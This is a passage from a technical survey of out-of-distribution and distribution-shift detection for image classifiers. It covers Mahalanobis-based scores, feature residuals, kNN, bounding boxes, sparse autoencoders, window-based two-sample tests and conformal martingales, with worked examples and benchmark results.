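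Deep SVDD can close the gap between classes by moving them together, but this requires discarding the features that distinguish them. If cats and dogs have to map to the same point, training can lead the network to ignore the shape of ears and muzzles, which might be what distinguishes an unseen fox from both. A uniformly scaling flow keeps all the information because it is invertible, but with a single bell curve as its target, its density has only one peak. It can't represent two separate classes exactly, because a path of fairly high density always connects them.

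Kernel SVDD can enclose several clusters separately, as the example with 0 and 4 suggested, but it needs features in which the classes form compact clusters. Fitting a separate Deep SVDD network to each class avoids the shared sphere, at the price of running every network on every input. A single network with one centre per class, like the prototypes of Orglmeister and colleagues, is cheaper, and its score can be the squared distance to the nearest centre:

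S(x) = minₖ ||φ(x) − cₖ||²

Giving each class its own centre requires class labels, which a classifier's training data already have. The labels also help to prevent collapse, because one output cannot match two different centres. If two equally common classes have fixed centres 4 units apart, the best constant output is the midpoint, which leaves every training example at a squared distance of 4 from its class centre. The network can reduce this loss only by learning features that distinguish the classes.

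## Summaries of the classifier's own internal features

An ordinary classifier already learns features that group its training images by class, so a detector can give each class its own region of feature space without training another network. The classifier computes these feature vectors anyway, and they are much shorter than images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, while the last feature vector has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 768 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Two photographs of the same breed of dog can also have similar feature vectors even if hardly any of their pixels match.

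The drawback is that training rewards only features that help distinguish the training classes. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both. Dietterich's experiment with six CIFAR-10 classes showed that networks lose some evidence of novelty this way.

Changing a classifier's features to improve its accuracy may make OOD images harder to detect. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the mean of its class. The penalty raised accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting OOD images from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is weak evidence, since the difference is small and part of Ray's detector was trained on images of house numbers, which also made up one of the OOD test sets.

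### A bell curve for each class

The best-known summary of this kind treats the feature vectors of each class as a bell curve. Fitting it requires the mean μₖ of each class k and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together. All classes share one matrix, computed from the n training vectors zᵢ and the means of their classes yᵢ:

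C = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), and its two features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1 for the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. The second input is more unusual because the class varies much less in that direction. Taking the square root of the distances does not change their order.

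Sharing one covariance matrix across classes keeps the number of estimates manageable. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries, and ImageNet-1K has only about 1,300 training images per class. But the classes differ in spread. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and found larger differences than sampling error would produce.

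Giving each class its own covariance matrix made detection worse on ImageNet. Linderman and colleagues drew the separate matrices towards their average to limit overfitting, but the AUROC on near-OOD images was 70.7%, compared with 79.3% for the same kind of model with a shared matrix. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class and needed only 512 features, separate matrices raised the near-OOD AUROC from 89.8% to 90.6%. A compromise reached 81.0% on ImageNet, slightly better than the shared matrix. It kept a separate variance for each feature in each class, ignored how features vary together, and allowed all the variances of a class to be larger or smaller than average.

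### Subtracting a background

Some features vary in much the same way in every class, so an unusual value says little about whether an image belongs to a new class. The relative Mahalanobis score removes their influence by fitting one more bell curve to the whole training set, regardless of class:

S(x) = minₖ Mₖ(x) − M₀(x)

Here Mₖ(x) is the squared distance to the mean of class k, and M₀(x) is the squared distance to the overall mean, measured with the covariance of the whole training set. Apart from a constant, the score is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the background density to the density of the best-fitting class. It therefore works like the corrections that divide a generative model's likelihood by that of a more general model.

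For example, let two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. The whole training set then has mean (0, 0), with a variance of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The inputs (0, 0) and (3, 3) are both at a squared distance of 9 from the nearest class mean. Their squared distances from the overall mean are 0 and 9.9, and subtracting these gives relative scores of 9 and −0.9. The relative score therefore marks the input between the classes as much more unusual than the other.

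The point (3, 3) gets the same score as the class mean (3, 0). The score does not depend on the second direction, because the classes do not differ in it, so it would not detect an unfamiliar image that was unusual only in that direction.

That weakness did not appear in Linderman and colleagues' average results. On CIFAR-100, the relative version raised the near-OOD AUROC from 58.9% to 80.2% and the far-OOD AUROC from 69.3% to 83.0%. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, the near-OOD AUROC rose only from 79.0% to 80.0%, and the far-OOD AUROC was 92.6% for both versions.

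The relative score has a second justification, based on the Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that always assigns some probability to a class that has not appeared before. When the known classes have many examples and are compact compared with the distances between them, the relative score closely follows the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the relative score and the mixture model had almost identical AUROCs.

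### Removing the length of the feature vector

Mahalanobis scores work much better with some classifiers than with others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs that researchers had checked for images of ImageNet's classes. The FPR95 was 31.3% for a ViT-B/16 with 84.5% ImageNet accuracy, but 58.2% for a SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy.

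They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, ||z||. If the features of a class followed a bell curve in 1,024 dimensions, nearly all of them would have about the same length. In the SwinV2-B, lengths varied widely within and between classes. Images with longer feature vectors got higher novelty scores, whether they were ID or OOD.

A shared covariance matrix can produce this effect. Suppose class A's feature vectors have a length of about 1, class B's have a length of about 10, and the two classes point in different directions. In a direction at right angles to both means, the standard deviation is 0.1 for class A and 1 for class B. If the classes are equally common, the shared standard deviation is about 0.71. An input 0.5 from A's mean in that direction is five of A's own standard deviations away but only 0.7 of the shared ones, so it is treated as familiar.

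*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score:

ẑ = z / ||z||

In the example, this shrinks B's standard deviation to about 0.1, the same as A's. The shared value is therefore about 0.1, so the input lies about 4.5 standard deviations from A's mean.

Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative one. For the SwinV2-B on NINCO, it fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Normalizing also helped with simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, which tend to activate a network weakly and so have short feature vectors. In 17 tests with such images, where failure meant accepting at least 10% of them, the plain score failed 10 tests with a SwinV2 and 14 with another transformer,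 while the normalized score failed none.

Normalizing discards the features' length, which can contain useful evidence, and it made the plain score worse for three of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three were transformers trained with a particular mixture of data augmentation and regularization, and their feature lengths were already close to what a bell curve predicts. For the larger one, the FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

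### The part of a feature vector that the classifier ignores

The logit for class k, wₖ·z, depends only on how far the feature vector z extends in the direction of the weights wₖ. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A summary of the features can detect these changes, which are invisible to any score computed from the logits.

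An earlier method, ViM (virtual-logit matching), fits a subspace to the training features and measures the length of the residual, the part of a new feature vector that lies outside the subspace. This is the reconstruction error of PCA applied to features instead of pixels. ViM combines this length with a score based on the logits, so it can flag an input that is unusual in either respect. However, the length does not show whether the residual points in a typical direction for the predicted class.

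Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use that direction. They split the feature vector according to the weights w of the predicted class:

z∥ = (z·w / ||w||²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

The first part determines the logit of the predicted class, and the second is the residual, z⊥. For each class, *CORE* averages the residuals of its training images and keeps the direction of the average, m. A new input's familiarity score is the cosine of the angle between its z⊥ and m, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

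Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and m = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The feature vectors (5, 3, 4) and (5, 4, −3) both give the predicted class a logit of 5 and have residuals of length 5, so neither quantity distinguishes the two inputs. But the first residual, (0, 3, 4), points along m and has a cosine of 1 with it, while the second, (0, 4, −3), has a cosine of 0 with m.

*CORE* rescales this cosine and the energy score, log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ), using their means and standard deviations on ID data, then adds them. The energy score is high when the logits are large. High totals indicate familiar inputs, so the novelty score is minus the total.

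In two tests, the two parts of the score had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40. This is better evidence that they fail on different inputs than the argument by Yang and colleagues, which relies on z∥ and z⊥ being perpendicular. Perpendicularity does not guarantee that the two parts fail on different inputs. The energy score uses the logits of all the classes, so the residual can affect it through the other classes' weights. Perpendicular vectors can also change together from one image to the next.

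Combining energy with the residual raised the AUROC to 84.9%, from 80.6% for energy alone and 81.3% for the residual alone, averaged over two classifiers for CIFAR-100 and three for ImageNet. The normalized Mahalanobis score reached 83.6%. These ImageNet tests used only about 1% of the training images to fit each summary, which puts some of the competing methods at a disadvantage. With all the training images and a ViT-B/16, *CORE* led normalized Mahalanobis by only 0.3 points, 85.1% to 84.8%.

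The residual can also worsen detection when the new classes closely resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC was 79.2% for energy alone and 77.4% for *CORE*. An unfamiliar animal may have much the same residual features as the known animal the classifier mistakes it for.

### Keeping every feature vector

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector hardly summarises the data at all. It stores the feature vectors of the training images, usually normalized to length 1, and scores a new input by its distance to the kth closest of them:

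S(x) = ||ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎||

Suppose the stored vectors are the single numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and ignore the normalization. With k = 2, an input's score is its distance from the second-closest stored number. The input 4 scores 2, its distance from the stored 2. The input 10.2 scores 7.2, its distance from the stored 3, although it lies only 0.2 from the stored 10. With k = 1 it would score 0.2, so one odd training image would be enough to make inputs near it look familiar.

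This method can follow clusters of any shape, including curved ones that a bell curve fits poorly, but its stored data grow with the training set. Whether the flexibility helps depends on the network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists near-OOD results for ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, kNN had an AUROC of 71.1% and the plain Mahalanobis score 55.4%. With a ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis did better, at 79.0% compared with 74.1% for kNN.

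In high dimensions, a few stored vectors can become the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. This problem, called hubness, may make OOD inputs seem closer to the training data than they should. Liu, Wu and colleagues studied a related problem, extreme values in the stored vectors, in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). For one feature, they found that the extreme training values were closer, on average, to the values of near-OOD images than to those of ID images.

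To fix this, they clip the stored values. For each feature j, they compute the mean μⱼ and a distance dⱼ such that a chosen percentage of the training values lie within dⱼ of the mean. They replace any stored value above μⱼ + dⱼ or below μⱼ − dⱼ with the nearer boundary. For example, if the mean is 0.5 and dⱼ is 0.4, a stored value of 1.5 becomes 0.9. They don't clip the values of new inputs.

Clipping lowered the FPR95 of kNN by 5.65 points on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, with ImageNet as ID data. Liu and colleagues count these photographs as near-OOD, but *CORE* and Yahiaoui and colleagues count them as far-OOD, so the result is not good evidence that clipping helps with the hardest inputs.

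### Boxes around groups of training images

A bounding box needs only the lowest and highest training value of each feature. If three training vectors are (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 5), their box runs from 1 to 3 in the first feature and from 4 to 6 in the second. Yahiaoui and colleagues score an input's novelty either by counting the features that fall outside the box or by adding up how far outside they fall. The input (2, 8) has a count of 1 and a total distance of 2, while (5, 8) has a count of 2 and a total distance of 4.

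One box around all the data would enclose a lot of empty space. In the earlier example of training points along the diagonal, (a, a) with a between 0 and 1, the box is the whole unit square, so it accepts (0, 1) even though no point in the square is farther from the diagonal. Splitting the points into ten equal groups along the diagonal gives ten small boxes that together cover a tenth of the square's area, and none of them contains (0, 1).

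Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore divide each class's training images into groups and fit a box to each group. The number of groups is the square root of the number of images in the class, rounded down, so a class with 5,000 images gets 70 groups. The grouping method minimizes the distance between the two most different images in each group, because a single distant image can stretch a box in many directions. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, using more groups slightly worsened near-OOD detection, probably because small groups give unreliable minimum and maximum values.

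A new input's score is the lowest it gets from any box of its predicted class. If the classifier is unsure of the class, the detector can instead average the scores for all classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. Suppose the classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and the closest boxes of these classes give counts of 10 and 40. The combined score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19.

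Convolutional layers need an extra step because each channel produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. Moving an object a few pixels changes many of these values, so the detector keeps only three numbers per channel: the lowest activation, the highest activation and the share of positions where the activation is positive.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the weighted count had an AUROC of 78.6% for near-OOD images and 95.1% for far-OOD images. It beat the kNN and Mahalanobis detectors in the comparison, but SCALE, which rescales the classifier's activations and then scores its logits, reached 81.4% and 96.5%. With transformers, the weighted count beat the best competing methods on near-OOD images, by 82.3% to 80.1% with a ViT-B/16 and by 83.0% to 79.0% with a Swin-T. The comparison did not include normalized Mahalanobis or *CORE*.

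### Sparse autoencoders

The autoencoders described earlier compress an input into a short code. A sparse autoencoder may use a code longer than its input, but it sets most of the numbers in the code to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of code in a detector called SAID.

SAID runs the training images through the trained classifier and saves the activations at several layers. For each layer, it then trains a separate sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations. The encoder computes a code, keeps its k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. For the vision transformer, each code has 2,048 numbers, of which at most 128 are kept in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder.

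SAID then discards the decoders. Instead of using reconstruction error as the novelty score, it averages the codes of the training images in each class and stores one mean code per class and layer. For a new image, it takes the classifier's predicted class c and compares the image's code zₗ at each layer l with the stored mean μ_c,ₗ:

sₗ(x) = zₗ·μ_c,ₗ / (||zₗ|| ||μ_c,ₗ||)

The cosine similarity of the two codes, averaged over the layers, measures familiarity, so one minus this average can serve as the novelty score.

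For example, with a code of five numbers and k = 2, an encoder output of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.7). The cosine similarity between this code and a class mean of (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.6) is about 0.99. Another image with the same predicted class has the code (0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), which shares only one active position with the first and has a similarity of about 0.36 to the class mean. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the codes and depends on which numbers are active and in what proportions.

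Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven other post-hoc detectors on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Best other" is the highest score among the other detectors in each row, and the last row compares averages over the eight datasets.

| OOD images | SAID, ViT-B/16 | Best other, ViT-B/16 | SAID, ResNet-50 | Best other, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near-OOD) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
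| NINCO (near-OOD) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| iNaturalist | 96.4 | 97.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.9 | 92.4 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.6 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Clothing | 98.2 | 95.0 | 99.6 | 97.9 |
| COVID-19 scans | 98.1 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Average | 92.4 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 89.3 |

With the vision transformer, SAID's average AUROC was three points higher than that of the plain Mahalanobis score, the best competitor. Its average FPR95 was 26.4%, against 33.9% for the next-best method. But most of the gain came from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without the digits, clothing and medical scans, SAID's average AUROC was 88.9%, compared with 87.5% for the relative Mahalanobis score. On the two near-OOD datasets, those two methods were practically equal.

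With ResNet-50, SAID had the highest average AUROC by only 0.3 points, and its FPR95 was 30.5%, compared with 29.3% for ViM. It was also eight points behind the largest-logit score on SSB-Hard. SAID's three-point lead with the transformer may overstate its advantage over the best earlier methods, because the seven competitors did not include normalized Mahalanobis, which had already improved on plain Mahalanobis with most ImageNet classifiers.

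Sparse codes may also help explain an alarm. For each number in a code, Karmacharya and colleagues collected the 25 training images that activated it most strongly and had GPT-5.5, a model that processes images and text, describe what the images had in common. The prompt included sample descriptions such as "white and brown dogs". For each of 400 test images, GPT-5.5 then judged whether the descriptions of the most active numbers fit the image. The descriptions fit ID images more often than OOD ones, especially in later layers. Because the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, this is limited evidence that people would find them accurate.

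### Which layers to summarise

SAID detected every OOD dataset better with several layers than with the last layer alone. The best single layer depended on the kind of shift. For NINCO it was the last layer, while textures and artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs were easier to detect from earlier layers. Corruption is a covariate shift, and a classifier that is robust to it may produce similar final features for clean and corrupted images, though its earlier layers can still contain evidence of the corruption.

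The gain from extra layers does not depend on sparse autoencoders. When Karmacharya and colleagues gave kNN the earlier layers, its AUROC rose by more than SAID's did, though SAID's final AUROC was still higher. The relative Mahalanobis score sometimes performed worse with the earlier layers. Extra layers add evidence, but also features that vary for irrelevant reasons.

Yahiaoui and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding earlier convolutional layers to their boxes one step at a time. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

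| Layers in the summary | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last feature vector only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Plus 1 convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Plus 2 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Plus 3 | 95.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| Plus 4 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

Using features from earlier layers raised far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 by more than six points and lowered near-OOD detection by more than three. Early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and small patterns, which differ between the training photographs and images of digits or textures but may not differ for a photograph of an unseen animal.

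A detector can also examine how the features change from one layer to the next. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, express what this could add as an identity. Let F be the final feature vector and R the activations of all the earlier layers, with distribution P for ID images and Q for OOD images. The difference between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, splits into two parts:

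KL(P(R,F) ‖ Q(R,F)) = KL(P(F) ‖ Q(F)) + average of KL(P(R|F) ‖ Q(R|F))

The first part is the difference visible in the final features. The second is the difference that remains in the earlier layers among images with the same final features, averaged over ID images. This second part can't be negative but can be zero, so only experiments can show whether earlier layers add useful evidence.

De la Jara and colleagues compute the average activations of each class at every layer and subtract them from an image's activations. For a new image, the final features determine which class averages to subtract. A small network, trained on in-distribution images, predicts the difference at each layer from the difference at the layer before. The detector divides each prediction error by its usual size, squares the results and adds them up. For example, an error of 0.3 where 0.1 is normal adds 9 to the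 total.

They then remove the part of this total that the final-layer score already predicts and add the rest to that score with a fixed weight of 0.3. They tested the combination on 38 networks with four ID datasets each. When the final-layer score was the normalized Mahalanobis score, the combination lowered the FPR95 in 131 of the 152 cases. The average FPR95 fell from 24.8% to 19.2% for far-OOD images, but only from 42.9% to 40.8% for near-OOD ones. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that an image of a new but similar class often passes through the layers in much the same way as images of the known class it resembles.

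## Detecting a shift across a stream of inputs

A novelty score is computed from one input, so it can't detect a change in how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose a tenth of the images sent to a digit classifier are zeros, and then the zeros stop arriving. The remaining images are still ordinary digits with ordinary scores. But if nothing had changed, only about 1 in 200 groups of 50 images would contain no zeros, so such a group is good evidence of a shift. Shift detectors therefore compare a group of recent inputs, called a window, with reference data from the training distribution.

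Windows also reveal shifts too slight to show in one input. Suppose ID scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a shift raises the mean to 0.3. A shifted input then scores higher than an ID input only 58% of the time. The average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a window of 100 shifted inputs has a higher average than a window of 100 ID inputs 98% of the time.

Averaging the scores can miss a shift that changes their spread but not their average. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) scored images by the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. They compared the average entropy of each window with that of the reference data. For ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K, this comparison had an AUROC of 52%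 with 500 images per window, close to chance. Their own detector, which uses the same entropies but checks ten points of their distribution, reached 99% with 50 images per window.

### Comparing two samples

In the standard method, a reducer first turns each image into a short list of numbers. A two-sample test then compares the lists from the window with those from the reference data and produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

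The reducer can be an autoencoder, PCA, or the classifier's own softmax output. With an autoencoder, the detector uses the latent code and ignores the reconstruction error.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. Let F(z) be the share of values that are at most z. The test measures the largest gap between the two shares:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_win(z)|

If the reference values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the window values are 3, 4, 5 and 6, then Z is 0.5, because half of the reference values are at most 2 and none of the window values are. A gap this large often arises by chance with four values on each side, but it would be strong evidence of a shift with hundreds.

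A latent code of 32 numbers needs 32 KS tests, and running each at the 5% level would produce too many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists at once. It averages a kernel k, such as the Gaussian kernel used in SVDD:

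MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the window − 2 × average k between them

The averages exclude each input's similarity to itself. For example, with the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), reference values 0 and 1, and window values 3 and 4, the average similarity is 0.368 within each group and about 0.005 between them, so MMD² is about 0.73. To get a p-value, the detector pools the two groups, splits them at random many times, and computes the fraction of splits that give an MMD² at least as high as the original.

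MMD can detect changes that separate KS tests on each feature miss. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they are always equal in the reference data but always opposite in the window. Neither feature's distribution has changed, so the KS tests detect no change, even though no list from the window matches any list from the reference data.

### An early comparison of reducers

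Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested these combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In some tests, they altered some or all of the test images with noise, rotations, shifts, zooming or adversarial changes. In others, they removed images of one class or combined such changes. Each autoencoder encoded an image as 32 numbers. They also tried an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

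The table gives the percentage of shifts detected at the 5% level, averaged over all these shifts, for windows of 50 and 1,000 images.

| Reducer | KS, 50 | KS, 1,000 | MMD, 50 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 26 | 54 | 22 | 55 |
| PCA | 30 | 54 | 33 | 55 |
| Trained autoencoder | 31 | 55 | 37 | 59 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 27 | 56 | 40 | 61 |
| Classifier's softmax output | 47 | 70 | 25 | 50 |

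KS tests on the classifier's softmax output worked best and needed no extra network. With MMD, the autoencoders did better than the softmax output, but the untrained autoencoder did at least as well as the trained one. An untrained encoder has learned nothing about the training data and mixes pixels at random. In this pipeline, the information about the training distribution comes from the stored reference sample, so the reducer only has to preserve differences between that sample and the new one.

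Some shifts remained hard to detect even with many images. When images were removed from one class, sometimes just a tenth of the class, the best combination detected the shift in only 7% of cases with 200 test images and 70% with 10,000. Detection was also difficult when a window mixed shifted and unshifted images. With 50 images, the detection rate was 61% for shifts that affected every image and 24% for shifts that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit such mixtures better.

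### Ten thresholds in place of the reference set

Both tests need the reference sample every time they run. Bar-Shalom and colleagues replaced the sample with ten pairs of numbers. Their method is based on selective classification, in which a classifier makes no prediction when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a prediction, and a fall in coverage can reveal a shift without labels.

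The detector first sorts the reference images by confidence, which is one minus the entropy of the softmax output. For each of ten target coverages, spread evenly between 10% and just under 100%, it searches for a threshold θⱼ and a lower bound bⱼ on the share of all ID inputs whose confidence is at least θⱼ. Each bound holds with high probability. The detector keeps these ten pairs and discards the reference images.

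For a new window, it computes the share ĉⱼ of images that reach each threshold and averages the shortfalls:

V = (1/10) Σⱼ max(0, bⱼ − ĉⱼ)

Suppose one bound is 0.40 and only 12 of 50 images reach its threshold, so the share is 0.24 and the shortfall is 0.16. If the other nine bounds hold, V is 0.016. Checking several thresholds matters because a shift may affect only part of the range. In one window of 1,000 ImageNet-O images, the bound near 90% coverage held, while the largest shortfall occurred near 40% coverage.

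The score ignores shares above their bounds, so it would miss a shift that only makes the classifier more confident. The bounds also describe all ID inputs, not a small sample. They were almost equal to the target coverages, so even without a shift, the share in a window of ten images would fall short of a given bound roughly half the time. The t-test that Bar-Shalom and colleagues use to raise the alarm assumes that V is zero without a shift, so for small windows it would be safer to set the threshold from unshifted windows of the same size.

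Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 49,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as reference data and the other 1,000 for the test windows. They repeated the experiments over 15 random splits with three classifiers. The shifts included noise, rotation, zooming out, two kinds of adversarial attack, and two sets of unusual photographs. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for distinguishing shifted from unshifted windows with a ResNet-50.

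| Images per window | Coverage | KS on softmax | MMD on features | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 61 | 75 | 64 |
| 20 | 88 | 73 | 79 | 73 |
| 50 | 95 | 87 | 87 | 74 |
| 100 | 93 | 89 | 83 | 80 |
| 200 | 97 | 94 | 83 | 84 |
| 500 | 98 | 99 | 83 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 90 |

Coverage's lead over KS was largest with small windows and disappeared at 500 images. MMD stopped improving, perhaps partly because its computational demands limited it to 1,000 reference images. An AUROC of 78% is still too low for a reliable alarm. With a threshold that accepted 95% of unshifted windows, the coverage detector missed 84% of shifted windows with ten images, 17% with 50, and 0.9% with 1,000.

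The next table shows how the computing resources each test needs grow with the data, where m is the number of reference images, k is the number of images in the window, and d is the length of each reduced list. O(k) means the resources needed grow in proportion to k.

| Method | Memory | Time per test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | O(k) | O(k) |
| Average entropy | O(m + k) | O(m + k) |
| KS | O(d(m + k)) | O(d(m log m + k log k)) |
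| MMD | O(m² + k² + mk) | O(d(m² + k² + mk)) |

In a simulation with a million reference samples and a window of ten, one coverage test took 0.47 milliseconds and one KS test on the softmax output took 95.3 seconds, about 200,000 times as long. Much of that gap is avoidable, because the KS test sorted the reference data again each time. A KS detector could sort the data once and then look up only the ten new values in each sorted list. It would still have to store a million values for each of 1,000 classes, while the coverage detector stores 20 numbers in all.

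### The wait for a full window

Such timings don't include the wait for a window of images to arrive. A window of 64 images takes 3.2 seconds to fill at 20 images per second and over a minute at one image per second.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, examined this trade-off for aerial photographs, with drones in mind. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others, keeping only the classes the collections shared. For one pair of collections, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

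For that pair, they compared eight window tests from two open-source libraries, with 16, 32 or 64 images per window. Detection rates generally rose with window size, but some tests needed much larger windows than others. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap, had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance detected few shifts in small windows. The detection rate is calculated only from shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

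Detectors that score one image at a time don't have to wait for a window to fill. The six that Almansour and Tonguz tested took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but their AUROC was only 71% to 77%, and their FPR95 was at least 83%. The Mahalanobis score had the highest AUROC but was the slowest. Speed also depended on the software, since the KS test ran faster in one library than in the other. The timings exclude the wait for a full window and the time taken to run the classifier.

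### Testing after every input

Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 100 separate unshifted windows, has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A martingale test avoids this problem by accumulating evidence over time, and it can update after each input instead of waiting for a window to fill.

It starts by converting each novelty score into a conformal p-value. This requires n calibration scores from held-out ID inputs. As *ConfHit* (2026) writes out for scores that run in the opposite direction, the formula adds 1 to both counts:

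p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05, where the added 1 counts the new input itself. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is 5%. This holds for any novelty score, but a poor one will also give OOD inputs ordinary p-values.

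The test then bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by a factor that is large for small p-values, such as

ε · p^(ε − 1), with ε between 0 and 1

If p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this factor averages exactly 1, so the wealth stays the same on average. A process with this property is called a martingale. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 2.24, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Four p-values of 0.05 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 25.

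Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs. An alarm set at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off when nothing has changed. The four p-values above would trigger it.

### Rain in a simulated braking system

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied this method to scores from a variational autoencoder (VAE) and from Deep SVDD, the network that maps training data close to a fixed centre. They monitored a regression network rather than a classifier. It estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a simulated car used the estimates to brake.

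The training set contained 8,160 images and the calibration set another 2,040, all with a rain setting between 0 and 20. In 92 of 200 test drives, the rain setting rose above 20. The network's average error on its own test images was 0.56 metres, but in one of the drives with heavier rain the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

The VAE detector made several reconstructions of each image, calculated a p-value from each one's error, and combined the p-values into a martingale for that image. It then kept a running total of the martingales' logarithms, subtracting a constant at each step so that the total stayed low in ordinary conditions. Deep SVDD produced only one p-value per image, so its martingale covered the most recent 5, 10 or 20 images.

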